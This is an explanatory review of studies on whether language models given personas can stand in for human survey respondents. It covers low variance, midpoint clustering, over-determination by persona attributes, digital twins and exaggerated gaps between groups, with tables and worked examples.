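*Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025) found a strong bias and low variance on each topic, with the bias changing at random from one topic to the next, and called this pattern machine bias. Earlier critics had mostly worried about social bias, in which a model represents some groups' opinions better than others'. If a model always answered like a young graduate, an analyst could measure that bias once and correct for it. When the bias changes at random, the error on taxes can't be used to correct the answers on immigration.

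Like the offsetting views in the American comparison, random errors largely cancel in an overall left–right score and can make a model look centrist. Such errors are hard to reconcile with the left-of-centre positions that many studies report for models without a persona, but both findings can hold if a model's answers lean modestly left on average and contain large errors in both directions. Motoki et al. (2025) report a somewhat similar pattern in ChatGPT. Its values differed from those of the average American, and the strength and direction of the political leanings in its text and images varied by theme.

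In one older line of work, the models' answers were too evenly spread rather than too narrow. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* put questions from the American Community Survey, a Census Bureau questionnaire, to 43 models. The models favoured certain positions and labels, such as whichever option had the letter A. Randomising the order of the options removed this preference, and the answers then approached an even split over all the options. On a five-point scale, an even split has a standard deviation of 1.41 and a mean of 3, the midpoint, so a reader who saw only the mean could mistake random answers for moderate ones.

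### Which question drew the middle answer

*Random Silicon Sampling* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest case of clustering on the midpoint. Sun and colleagues drew each persona's race, gender, age, ideology, party and three other traits separately from the percentages for the whole group, rather than copying each persona from a real participant. GPT-3.5 then answered as 5,441 such personas, to match the 2020 American National Election Studies. This worked very well on the presidential vote, where over ten runs an average of 57.4% of the personas chose Joe Biden, against 58.9% of the real respondents.

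The researchers next asked ten questions on other subjects, and the overall distribution matched on only one. The question with the conspicuous middle was how much climate change is currently affecting severe weather or temperature patterns in the United States. These are the answers in per cent:

| | Not at all | A little | A moderate amount | A lot | A great deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real men | 10.7 | 17.5 | 19.3 | 18.2 | 34.4 |
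| Generated men | 0.7 | 15.9 | 53.0 | 7.9 | 22.5 |
| Real conservatives | 22.0 | 30.8 | 27.2 | 10.9 | 9.1 |
| Generated conservatives | 2.5 | 33.9 | 55.6 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Real liberals | 0.9 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 20.3 | 67.5 |
| Generated liberals | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.3 | 15.9 | 63.7 |

With the options numbered from 1 to 5, the real men average 3.48 and the generated men 3.36, a small difference. But the variance of the generated answers is only 0.54 times that of the real ones. More than half of the generated men chose the middle option, compared with fewer than one in five real men, and almost none of the generated men answered that there is no effect at all.

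Most of the personas that chose the midpoint were conservatives, moderates and independents. Most liberal personas chose "a great deal", as real liberals do. Answers to a question about the state of the economy also clustered at the midpoint, with 93% of independent personas answering "neither good nor bad", compared with 39% of real independents.

On most of the other questions, the personas agreed with one another far more than real people did, and their shared answer was not always neutral. When asked whether growing racial and ethnic diversity makes the country better, worse or no different, 95% of generated women said better, compared with 56% of real women. Similarly, 95% of generated men said it makes no difference to a family if the man goes out to work and the woman stays at home, compared with 63% of real men.

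Sun and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's training to avoid harmful statements pushed the model towards inoffensive answers. Their tables also support a second explanation, in which the model turned a majority into near-unanimity. Women's most common real answer on diversity was "better", and men's on family roles was "no difference". Among real Republicans, however, about half said diversity makes no difference and 38% said it makes the country better, while 72% of the Republican personas chose "better". Only the first explanation can account for the personas favouring the less common answer.

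The only question that matched overall asked whether the government should try to reduce income differences. Among white respondents, 44.9% of the real people and 45.0% of the personas were in favour. But 92% of generated Democrats were in favour, compared with 70% of real ones, and 75% of generated Republicans were opposed, compared with 53% of real ones. Among independents, 79% of the generated respondents chose "neither favor nor oppose", compared with 41% of the real ones. The generated answers were too uniform within each group, and the errors cancelled out in the total. A match on a single question can therefore hide generated respondents who resemble no real person, so *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) compares complete sets of answers instead of one question at a time.

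### GPT-5.4 and the World Values Survey in Singapore

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, the August 2026 comparison of a fast and a slow procedure, suggests that the problem persists in GPT-5.4, which is several generations newer than GPT-3.5. Its researchers described 2,012 Singaporean participants in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and morals, by 14 traits, such as age, religion, ethnicity and job. They then generated thirty sets of answers per person at a temperature of 1. Eight questions were about the effects of immigration, and nineteen were about whether acts such as divorce, tax evasion or terrorism are justifiable, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("always").

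The generated means differed from the human ones by an average of 0.40 human standard deviations with the slow procedure, which asks a few questions at a time, and 0.37 with the fast one, which asks everything at once. The generated answers were less spread out than the human ones on every question, and their standard deviation averaged 24% (slow) and 23% (fast) of the human one. The study discusses this as variance, but the figures are ratios of standard deviations. For a single question, a standard deviation ratio of 0.24 means a variance ratio of about 0.06.

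The 24% probably makes individual answers look narrower than they were. Take fare evasion on public transport, for which the slow sample has a mean of 1.44. Participants can answer only in whole numbers, so the smallest possible spread with that mean comes from 56% answering 1 and 44% answering 2. Its standard deviation is

√(0.56 × 0.44) = 0.50.

The study reports a standard deviation (SD) of 0.38 for the generated answers on fare evasion, which is too low for any set of whole-number answers with the reported mean. Most likely, the researchers averaged each persona's thirty answers before calculating the SD, which would remove most of the run-to-run variation. With single answers, the SD ratio would be at least 0.30 instead of 0.23, a meaningful difference that would still leave the spread of generated answers very narrow.

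Averaging can't explain the eight questions on which the standard deviation was 0.00 in both generated samples. Seven of them concerned serious wrongs, such as theft, bribery, wife-beating and terrorism, and every persona gave practically the same answer, "never justifiable". Real Singaporeans mostly condemn these things too, but not unanimously. Some of the human spread may be error, since people mishear questions and answer carelessly, and a model need not reproduce that. But carelessness is a poor explanation for the gap on the death penalty, where the standard deviation was 2.99 for human answers and 0.64 for generated ones.

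The slow sample kept 70% of the human standard deviation on the homosexuality question, more than on any other. The researchers think the model identified homosexuality as the one moral issue on which Singapore is openly divided.

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports a smaller loss of variance, with variance ratios of 0.67 to 0.85 for language models (SD ratios of 0.82 to 0.92). A random forest, a standard statistical method that averages many decision trees, had a variance ratio of 0.72 on the same task, so the language models did about as well or better. Questions tied to party kept nearly all their variance, while questions of personal judgement lost most of it. This difference may help to explain the Singaporean result, in which GPT-5.4 gave nearly all the personas the same answer on theft or the death penalty. The questions there were largely moral judgements,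 and the personas included no party or ideology to distinguish them.

### Generated averages more extreme than human ones

If models always moved towards the middle, a generated mean would always be closer to the midpoint than the human mean. Often it is further away. The Singapore study contains both cases, and these are the results of its slow procedure on the scale from 1 to 10, whose midpoint is 5.5:

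| Is it justifiable? | Human mean | Generated mean | Human SD | Generated SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits fraud | 2.51 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.00 |
| Suicide | 2.42 | 1.77 | 2.26 | 0.42 |
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 5.05 | 2.99 | 2.08 |
| Death penalty | 4.70 | 5.39 | 2.99 | 0.64 |

The model's answers were more extreme than the public's on benefits fraud and suicide, and closer to the middle on homosexuality and the death penalty. Their standard deviation was smaller than the public's on all four topics. The immigration questions offered "disagree", "hard to say" and "agree", and the model's answers could be extreme there too. Nearly all its personas agreed that immigration fills important job vacancies, while the average Singaporean was only slightly on the agreeing side of "hard to say".

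Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses*, found the same combination in a study unrelated to politics. They interviewed staff of after-school programmes about exercise and health, and 19 of them also filled in a questionnaire on why they exercise. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then answered the questionnaire as each of the 19, with or without the interview transcript. The models' average agreement was lower than the staff's on statements with low staff agreement and higher on those with high staff agreement. Their answers also had lower variance than the staff's under every condition.

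The interviews brought the model's answers closer to each person's own but hardly changed the averages. A model given only the research background and the statements produced roughly the same averages, so the wording of a statement seems to have affected the average more than which person the model was simulating. With 19 people, the human averages are imprecise, and the study can't show how large the exaggeration would be elsewhere. It does show that giving a model detailed information about a person doesn't necessarily move its averages away from the extremes.

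### What happens when a model picks the likeliest answer

A model can produce both the moderate and the extreme averages if, like the judge in Suchecki and Florès, it always gives the most common answer among the people who match a persona. In this invented example, one such group answers three questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Human mean | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
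| A complicated trade policy | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 3.0 | 3 |
| Is bribery acceptable? | 55% | 25% | 10% | 6% | 4% | 1.8 | 1 |
| A divisive moral issue | 35% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 25% | 2.8 | 1 |

The model always gives the public's most common answer, so its answers have zero spread on all three questions. On trade that answer is the midpoint, so the model looks perfectly centrist. On bribery it is at the severe end of the scale, so the model looks more severe than the public. This must happen whenever the most common answer is at an end of the scale, because the average of any group that isn't unanimous lies between the ends. On the moral issue the public is split and its average is near the middle, but the model gives the larger camp's answer, which is at the extreme.

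The third question also shows how unstable such answers can be. If a new version of the model or a slightly different prompt makes 5 a little more likely than 1, the model's answer jumps from one end of the scale to the other, even though the group it represents has hardly changed. Across many topics, such errors would look random, much as the machine-bias study describes.

A sample usually contains several kinds of persona, and the rule applies to each kind separately. That would explain the answers to the income question in Sun and colleagues, where Democrats clustered on "favor", Republicans on "oppose" and independents on "neither". This clustering makes partisans look extreme and independents look centrist.

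The rule describes sampling at a temperature of 0, but most of these studies used a temperature of 1. This difference in temperature hardly matters when the model gives one answer a probability close to 1, as GPT-5.4 must have done on the question about theft. When no answer is that probable, the answers still vary somewhat, as they did on the question about homosexuality.

The model's most likely answer may also differ from the group's. The men surveyed most often said that climate change affects American weather "a great deal", at 34%, so a model that always gave their most common answer would have chosen the end of the scale. GPT-3.5's answers were instead concentrated too heavily in the middle.

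## Repeated prompts and comparisons with the same individuals

Comparing a sample of generated answers with a sample of human answers can show that the generated ones vary too little, but not how the model arrived at any one of them. Researchers learn more by repeating the same prompt and by comparing each generated answer with the answer of the real person the persona describes.

A real participant would probably give the same answer if interviewed again a week later, so a stable answer isn't wrong in itself. But a persona like the Polish woman in the example prompt fits many people. If the model samples from those people, its answers across repeated calls should differ about as often as theirs do. A model that instead estimates the typical answer and gives that will repeat itself nearly every time.

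### The "correct answer" effect in GPT-3.5

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, came across this behaviour by accident while testing whether a version of GPT-3.5 would reproduce the results of psychology experiments. They took 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated published experiments with new participants, and ran each about 1,000 times at a temperature of 1.

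In six of the 14 studies, practically every run gave the same answer to a central question, which left no variation to analyse. These questions included whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and whether participants would rather have $50 or a kiss from their favourite film star. People disagree on both, but the model answered as if each had a right answer, so Park and colleagues called this the "correct answer" effect. They had not considered this possibility when they registered their analysis plan.

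The model could vary its answers when the question was open-ended. When asked for a long-term goal, it gave different answers across runs, including becoming fluent in Spanish, going freelance as a software developer and achieving financial freedom. In a follow-up, the "correct answers" persisted when the demographic details in the prompt were changed. Most also persisted when the options were reordered, but the model's stated political leaning flipped.

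The other eight studies suggest that low variation can inflate an experiment's effect sizes. Psychologists often report the size of an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. If the answers hardly vary, the standard deviation is tiny and even a small difference produces a huge d. One study tested whether an expensive example of a cheap kind of gift seems more generous than a cheap example of an expensive kind. Cohen's d was 0.78 among the Many Labs 2 participants and 9.25 in GPT-3.5's answers.

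GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest. Repeating prompts in this way is still informative with newer models, as Jang, Kim and Lee showed by running each GPT-4o prompt fifty times.

### The same persona asked three times

Suchecki and Florès collected both kinds of evidence in the November 2026 study that supplied the Polish example. Their 14,000 personas describe 500 real participants from each of 28 European countries. The 15 questions cover trust in other people, politics, immigration, redistribution, authority, climate change, religion and life satisfaction. Each participant had answered the same questions, so every generated answer can be compared with the real person's answer.

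The repetition experiment used 1,000 of the personas, drawn at random within countries. For each persona, GPT-5-mini answered every question three times, in separate calls. This model's temperature is fixed at 1. The experiment excluded Gemini, which had been run at temperature 0, because its answers would have been almost identical each time.

Among three calls with the same persona and question, a given pair gave the same answer 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed 57.9% of the time. Two survey participants picked at random would agree less than 30% of the time, since the most common answer to a question drew only 29.8% of people on average. People with similar attributes agree somewhat more often than random pairs, but the attributes predict too little of their answers to bring agreement close to 70%.

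With the variance of human answers to each question set to 1, the run-to-run variance of GPT-5-mini averaged 0.098. The human variance that the persona leaves unexplained averaged 0.808, so repeating the prompt produced only 12% of the variation it should have. This share ranged from 4.5% for life satisfaction to 31.5% for whether the country needs loyalty towards its leaders. Repeating the prompt more times would measure this variation more precisely but would not increase it.

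### A random draw or a typical answer?

Suchecki and Florès also tested the judge idea on the full sample. They used a regression to estimate each participant's expected answer, meaning the average answer of people with the same attributes. They left each participant's own answers out of that participant's estimate.

It helps to work out what two ideal models would do. A perfect sampler would draw a random answer from the people who fit the persona. A perfect judge would always give their average answer. If the persona explains a share R² of the variance in human answers, the correlations with the answers of the matched individuals would be

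perfect sampler: R² ≈ 0.19

perfect judge: √R² ≈ 0.44.

The sampler does worse because it adds one random person's quirks to a comparison that already includes another person's. The table compares both ideals with the two real models, again with human variance set to 1.

| | Variance explained by the persona | Run-to-run variance | Correlation with the expected answer | Correlation with the matched individual |
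|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect sampler | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Perfect judge | 0.19 | 0 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | not measured | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.098 | 0.55 | 0.26 |

Correlations of 0.28 and 0.26 with the real individuals are too weak for the models to stand in for particular people. This is not an argument against using silicon sampling to describe a population, because even a perfect sample would have lower correlations with those individuals. If anything, the models' higher correlations suggest that they are not sampling.

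The models also predict people's answers less well than an ordinary regression, which reaches 0.44 with the same 31 attributes when trained on other people's answers. One reason is that the models' answers depend on the persona in ways that people's don't. Suchecki and Florès report how steeply each model's answers rise with the expected human answer. These slopes imply that only about half of Gemini's persona-driven variation, and a little less than half of GPT-5-mini's, follows the human pattern. The rest consists of differences between personas that don't appear in the survey.

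The average answers are often inaccurate as well. Across the 15 questions, the mean generated answer differed from the human mean by an average of 0.44 human standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini, ignoring direction. Both models overstated people's interest in politics, worry about climate change and support for redistribution, and understated how religious they are.

Suchecki and Florès also give some weight to a less persuasive result. Once they removed these shifts in the averages, the generated answers were closer to the expected answers than real people's answers were. The average squared distance was 0.587 for Gemini and 0.434 for GPT-5-mini, against 0.808 for people. However, any sufficiently narrow set of answers will pass this test. A program that ignored the persona and gave everyone the overall human average would score about 0.2, better than either model. The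 correlations with the expected answer are stronger evidence because a program can't raise them just by narrowing the range of its answers.

### Over-determination and low variance

Suchecki and Florès's main finding, which they call over-determination, is that the persona determines the generated answer far more strongly than it determines the answer of the person it describes. In the table, the persona accounts for 3.2 times as much variance in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's.

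This is easy to confuse with low variance, and the two often occur together, but each can occur without the other. For example, when asked whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn, GPT-5-mini gave answers that varied more than people's, with a variance ratio of about 1.5 in the repetition experiment. Yet in the main study, the persona alone produced 1.22 times the total human variance, more than five times what it explains among people. Gemini's figure was almost identical. Rule-followers and free spirits disagree about obedience much more in the generated data than they do in Europe.

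Interest in politics shows the reverse. GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" for 88.6% of its personas, compared with 33.2% of the real participants. A fifth of the participants said they were not at all interested, but the model gave that answer only about once in a thousand times. The variance ratio was 0.13. Personal attributes explained less of the variance in the model's answers (0.054) than in the participants' (0.208), because the model gave almost every persona the same answer.

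The models also rank differently on the two problems. GPT-5-mini's answers have a narrower spread overall, but Gemini's contain more variation that comes from the persona. Rescaling GPT-5-mini's answers to match the total human variance would also increase the persona's influence, and people with the same description would still hardly disagree.

Much of that influence comes from the attribute closest in meaning to the question. In GPT-5-mini's answers, "doing what is told and following rules" accounted for 67% of the predictable variation on obedience, and "caring for nature and the environment" accounted for 70% on worry about climate change. On personal responsibility for climate change, caring for nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers but 25% in people's. Across all questions, country accounted for about a third of the predictable variation in people's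 answers, compared with 9% in GPT-5-mini's.

Some of this may come from the layout of the prompt. The list of 21 values always came immediately before the question, and Suchecki and Florès did not try other orders or shuffle the answer options. The prompt also told the model to play "a consumer", an odd description for someone answering questions about obedience and immigration.

### Removing the most informative attributes

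If a prompt gives less information about a person, a sampler should generate more varied answers to it. For example, if the prompt leaves out how much a woman cares about nature, the people who fit the description will include some who care a great deal and some who don't care at all, so they will disagree more about the climate. The total variance of the sample should stay the same, because variation that was between personas will instead appear among repeated answers for the same persona.

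Suchecki and Florès tried this with GPT-5-mini, although they were mainly interested in which attributes the model relied on. For each question, they identified the three attributes that best predicted the model's answers and withheld them from 1,000 personas. In one version they deleted the lines listing those attributes, and in another they replaced the values with "not recorded".

The variance ratio fell from 0.613 with the full persona to 0.428 with the lines deleted and 0.420 with the values marked as missing. The share of answers on the most common option rose from 45% to 55%. On life satisfaction, only about a fifth of the original variance remained without the person's income situation, health and main activity. This is what one would expect from a judge, who has fewer reasons to tell people apart when given less information, and the opposite of what one would expect from a sampler.

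On both immigration questions and on interest in politics, however, the persona explained more variation after the three attributes were removed. The model relied on other attributes instead, such as education on the political interest question and a taste for new experiences on the immigration questions. Across all the questions, the remaining attributes made up for only 14 to 19% of the lost persona-driven variation.

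### Digital twins with five hundred answers each

One possible remedy is a digital twin, a longer persona description with enough information about one real person for the model to be able, in principle, to answer as that person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested digital twins in 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, ranging from willingness to share a news article to views on hiring by algorithm.

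Their twins represented members of an American panel who had answered more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking, finances and background, taking almost two and a half hours on average. The researchers put all of a person's answers, about 128,000 characters, into the prompt. They then invited the same people back for new studies, in which 1,784 took part, and gave the twins the same questions. The main results come from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0.7.

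To see what the information was worth, Peng and colleagues compared the twins with personas containing only 14 demographic facts, with a prompt containing no personal information, and with random numbers. They measured accuracy as

1 − (average absolute difference from the person's answer ÷ length of the scale).

| | Accuracy | Correlation with the individual |
|---|---|---|
| Full twin | 0.748 | 0.197 |
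| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random numbers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Hundreds of extra answers barely changed the accuracy, but this measure favors models that stay near the middle. If people's answers were spread evenly along a scale, a program that always chose the midpoint would score 0.75. The correlation, calculated across people for each outcome, is a better measure of whether the twins can distinguish individuals, and the extra answers did improve it.

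Peng and colleagues explain the difference with an example of two people who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. If the twins made from demographics both give a rating of 3, each is off by one point. Full twins that give ratings of 3 and 5 are also off by one point each, but they rank the two people correctly.

The full twins still varied too little, with a standard deviation below the human one in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information (an average difference of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins remain too close to the model's default answers. That is probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the influence of those defaults, because a narrow set of answers will nearly always be closer to another narrow set than to the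 scattered answers of real people.

Correlations were lower for political questions than for most other subjects. The twins were more accurate for people with moderate political views than for people with more extreme ones, as one would expect if the model moves everyone's answers towards the centre.

An earlier project used two-hour interviews to build agents simulating more than 1,000 people, and reported a much higher correlation. But it calculated the correlation across questions for each person. An agent scores well on that measure if it predicts which statements most people agree with, even if it can't predict how this person differs from them. A pollster usually needs to know who supports a policy and who opposes it, which requires comparing answers across people.

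The problem is only partly due to the model. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard prediction method that combines many decision trees, on the same personal information and up to 650 people's actual answers to each new question. The correlation between its predictions and people's answers stayed below 0.29. The twins, which were given no answers to the new questions, did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 people. So even 500 answers leave most of a person's next answer unpredictable, and a model that gives its best guess each time will omit that unpredictable variation. The twins' answers correlated slightly better with their humans' answers at a temperature of 0 (0.232) than at 0.7, because adding randomness to a best guess makes it less accurate.

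### Could noise in human answers explain the gap?

People misread questions, answer according to a passing mood and change their minds within a week. No description of a person can predict that kind of variation, so a persona may predict people's real attitudes better than the figure of 0.192 suggests. The model may look too predictable only because human answers are so noisy.

Suchecki and Florès take this objection seriously and calculate how much noise it would need. The reliability of a question is the share of the variance in its answers that isn't noise. Dividing by it gives the share of the lasting variation that the persona explains:

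corrected R² = observed R² ÷ reliability.

The European Social Survey data they used contain one answer per person and question, so they could not measure human reliability and tried a range of values instead. For GPT-5-mini they could measure it from the three repeated calls, and the correction raised the share explained by the persona from 0.731 to 0.88. (These are shares of the model's own variance, which is why they are higher than the 0.468 in human units.)

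If 30% of the variance in human answers is noise, the human figure rises from 0.19 to 0.27, and if half is noise, it rises to 0.38. In both cases, the persona still explains more of GPT-5-mini's variation than of people's on all 15 questions. For the typical question, the two would be equal only if 78% of the variation in Europeans' answers were noise, a reliability of 0.22. The objection is strongest for interest in politics, where 67% would be enough. Some survey questions are bad, but an entire survey of that quality would be useless for studying opinion.

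Noise does not explain the missing run-to-run variation either. At a reliability of 0.7, noise accounts for 0.30 of the 0.808 variance that the persona leaves unexplained among people, and lasting disagreement between people with similar attributes accounts for the other 0.51. GPT-5-mini's run-to-run variance is 0.098, which is less than the noise alone. Even if a simulation should leave the noise out, the lasting disagreement would still be missing.

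Noise in the human answers also lowers their correlation with the digital twins' answers, multiplying it by the square root of the human answers' reliability. If half the variance in people's answers were noise, the twins' average correlation of 0.197 would correspond to about 0.28 with the people's stable views, which is still low.

### Repeating a whole survey

Noise in individual answers largely averages out in a big sample, which is why two good polls in the same week usually agree. Steffen Jahn, Tobias Klinke, Daniel Guhl and Maja Murr tested whether silicon samples, which are survey answers generated by language models, are as repeatable. *Consistently Wrong*, on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), summarises their study. They ran the same 123-variable survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with a new human sample each week, and generated 21 synthetic datasets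 with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini.

Three ways of producing the synthetic respondents differed in how consistent their results were between waves. Asking for a whole batch in a single prompt gave unstable results, which passed an average of 59% of the consistency checks. Generating the respondents one after another raised this to 75%. A two-stage method, which first creates a varied set of personas and then expands it into a larger sample, reached 86%, practically the same as the 87% for the human samples.

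Agreement with the human samples was much worse, staying below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions, and the methods that made the results more repeatable did far less to make them more accurate. If a company reruns its synthetic survey and gets the same result, its method is stable, but the second run probably repeats the errors of the first. According to CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, demographics and broad preferences were easiest to reproduce, while perceptions of products and relationships between variables were considerably less stable. Political opinions may behave differently from opinions about meat substitutes, and nobody seems to have run the same three-wave test on them.

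## Differences between groups and links between opinions

Language models can exaggerate the gaps between political groups, even though the simplest explanation for their narrow answers, that they pull everyone towards the centre, would mean smaller gaps. If a model moved every answer a fifth of the way to the same middle point, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican would also shrink by a fifth. Bisbee and colleagues found in 2023 that the partisans ChatGPT simulated disliked each other more than real partisans do, but the exaggeration shrank after OpenAI updated the model. Tests of newer models on many more topics still find exaggerated gaps, though not everywhere.

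In one of these tests, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) at Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, examined whether digital twins can replicate the results of high-quality opinion polls. Their report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, concludes that the twins estimate the public mood poorly and make especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

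Those last two findings can hardly both apply to the same question. If 98% of all synthetic respondents give the same answer, two groups of equal size can differ by at most 4 points (100% against 96%). But a model may well make one error on some questions and the other on different questions, as GPT-5-mini did in the European data on obedience and on interest in politics.

### A yes-or-no question in two parties

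A model's answers can put two parties too far apart while making the members of each party agree too much. In an invented example, a hundred Democrats and a hundred Republicans say whether they support a higher minimum wage. A model then answers for each of them, using a persona that gives only the person's party.

| | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Everyone in favour | Between-persona variance | Within-persona variance | Total variance | Share explained by party |
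|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 40% | 55% | 0.0225 | 0.2250 | 0.2475 | 9% |
| Model | 95% | 15% | 55% | 0.1600 | 0.0875 | 0.2475 | 65% |

If "yes" is coded as 1 and "no" as 0, the variance within a group is p(1 − p), where p is the share of the group that says yes. This variance is 0.21 for the real Democrats and 0.24 for the real Republicans, which averages 0.225. Each party's mean is 0.15 away from the overall mean of 0.55, so the variance between the parties is 0.15², or 0.0225.

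The model matches the overall share in favour exactly, so its variance ratio is exactly 1, because the total variance on a yes-or-no question depends only on that share (0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475). Since the total is fixed, any extra difference between the parties means less disagreement within them. Of the 200 real people, 70 disagree with most of their own party (30 Democrats and 40 Republicans), compared with only 20 of the synthetic respondents. A pollster who checked only the overall share and the total variance would miss this difference.

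A model that really pulled everyone towards the centre would instead make the parties too similar and slightly overstate the disagreement within each. It might, for example, put 58% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans in favour.

### Real and generated party divisions

The invented percentages are plausible. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared models with the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of social attitudes in the United States. Among real Americans, political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, while in the models' answers they appear to explain 60 to 69%. Political views explain only about 1.5% of the real variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in a model's answers. The answers about banks therefore show a political division that hardly exists among real Americans, rather than an exaggerated version of a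 familiar one.

These are the most dramatic cases. A second measure, which doesn't depend on how the researchers coded the answers, gives a better idea of how common exaggeration is. In 22 of 40 combinations of question and group, the link between group and answer was clearly stronger in the answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet than in people's answers. Exaggeration was therefore the most common result, but the other 18 combinations did not clearly show it.

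The same study compared models with the World Values Survey, using countries as the groups, and found that a persona's country also affected the answers too much. In the European data, by contrast, country affected GPT-5-mini's answers less than it affects people's. This may be because the European personas included a long list of values, whereas a model given a shorter description might rely on nationality instead. Nobody has tested this explanation by adding and removing the values while keeping everything else the same.

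If models learn about groups partly from what outsiders write about them, they are likely to exaggerate. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) tested this idea by comparing models' answers with those of members of demographic groups and of outsiders imitating them. On questions about how hard it is to belong to a racial group, or to a group defined by a combination of traits, outsiders overstated the difficulty compared with members, and the models overstated it even more. The study also generated 100 answers for each group and measured their diversity in four ways. They were less diverse than the human answers for every group and every type of question. The models are now old, but the result fits the suggestion by Bisbee and colleagues' reviewer that a model told "You are a Republican" describes a Republican as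 others imagine one.

### Ten surveys from the United States and Canada

Most of the evidence for exaggerated gaps comes from questions tied to politics or identity. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) covered health, employment, crime, technology use, education and values as well as politics. Three leading models answered questions from ten high-quality surveys as if they belonged to groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment.

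The models made differences between groups too small on some topics and too large on others. On certain questions about people's lives, such as their access to services, they erased differences found in the survey data. On other questions, they exaggerated differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity. They also rarely matched the survey data on which groups differ most. An analyst can't correct the results by reducing every gap by the same amount, because that would further shrink the gaps that are already too small.

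Ratto also compared the models with a very crude alternative, which is to assign every group the survey's average answer. This ignores group differences altogether, yet it was more accurate than the models' answers for specific groups. It may seem odd that a model that knows something about groups can do worse than a method that treats them all alike. Write d for the distance between a group's real average and the survey average, and m for the distance between the model's figure for that group and the same survey average. The model is closer to the truth only if

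|m − d| < |d|,

which requires m to lie between 0 and 2d. A model can get the direction of a difference right and still lose if it more than doubles the size. In the invented example, real Democrats are 15 points above the average and the model puts them 40 points above it. The model's error is 25 points, while a pollster who ignored party would be wrong by 15.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the average comes from the real survey, which a company that replaces the survey won't have. A model can also do worse than the average because it misjudges the public as a whole, even if all its gaps between groups are correct. In the European data, the generated averages were off by nearly half a standard deviation, which could be enough to cause this. The result is still worrying for anyone who buys synthetic respondents to learn how groups differ, because the models did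 not beat a method that assumes no group differences.

Across all the questions, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Switching models doesn't reliably help. Ratto found that different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. Suchecki and Florès report similar disagreements about whole populations. Gemini's personas were less trusting than real Europeans by 0.56 standard deviations, while GPT-5-mini's were more trusting by 0.49. On whether immigrants make a country a better place to live, the two models' averages were a standard deviation apart, with the real average in between.

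Personas may have far less effect when the model writes freely. *DOCKET* (2026) tested models on the public comments that American federal agencies must invite on proposed regulations. These comments come from many kinds of people and organisations with different concerns. Telling a model which group to speak for barely changed the points it raised. The models spread their points almost evenly over a proposal's provisions, while people concentrated on a few. The models agreed most with government and industry.

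*DOCKET* offers the formal language of regulatory comments as one explanation, since government and industry also write that way. Another is that the models were trained on more realistic examples of how groups answer surveys than of how they comment on regulations. Either would explain why a persona can have too much influence on a survey answer and too little on a regulatory comment. Writing a comment also requires knowing which of a regulation's many provisions the group cares about, whereas a survey names the issue and the model only has to guess which side the group takes.

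### Small groups and the order of a description

Pollsters would most like help with small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a poll of 1,000 people will include about ten of its members, and the margin of error on a percentage for that group will be around 31 points. Statisticians usually respond by using multilevel regression and poststratification, which borrows information from larger groups. Synthetic respondents seem to offer a way around the shortage, because a model can generate a thousand simulated members of any group.

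In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tested how well 18 models, from large commercial ones to very small ones, could predict people's answers to policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study. The models beat random guessing, and the larger ones generally did better, but they did substantially worse on less common groups such as Black Republicans. On every issue, the models relied heavily on the person's party, and there was much less evidence that they used other characteristics accurately.

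That reliance helps explain why models do poorly on rare groups. A model that relies mainly on party will give a Black Republican its typical Republican answer, and most Republicans are white. This often works for white Republicans, so a model can score well overall and still fail on people for whom party is a poor guide. Generating a thousand synthetic Black Republicans would make the margin of error look small without correcting the error, because they would all share it.

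Shor and colleagues also reordered the facts in the persona without changing the wording. This alone could move estimates of public opinion by ten percentage points or more, compared with a margin of error of about three points for an ordinary poll of 1,000 people. A real person's opinion can't depend on whether a researcher lists their age before their income, so all this variation is error, and a pollster who uses a single order will never see it.

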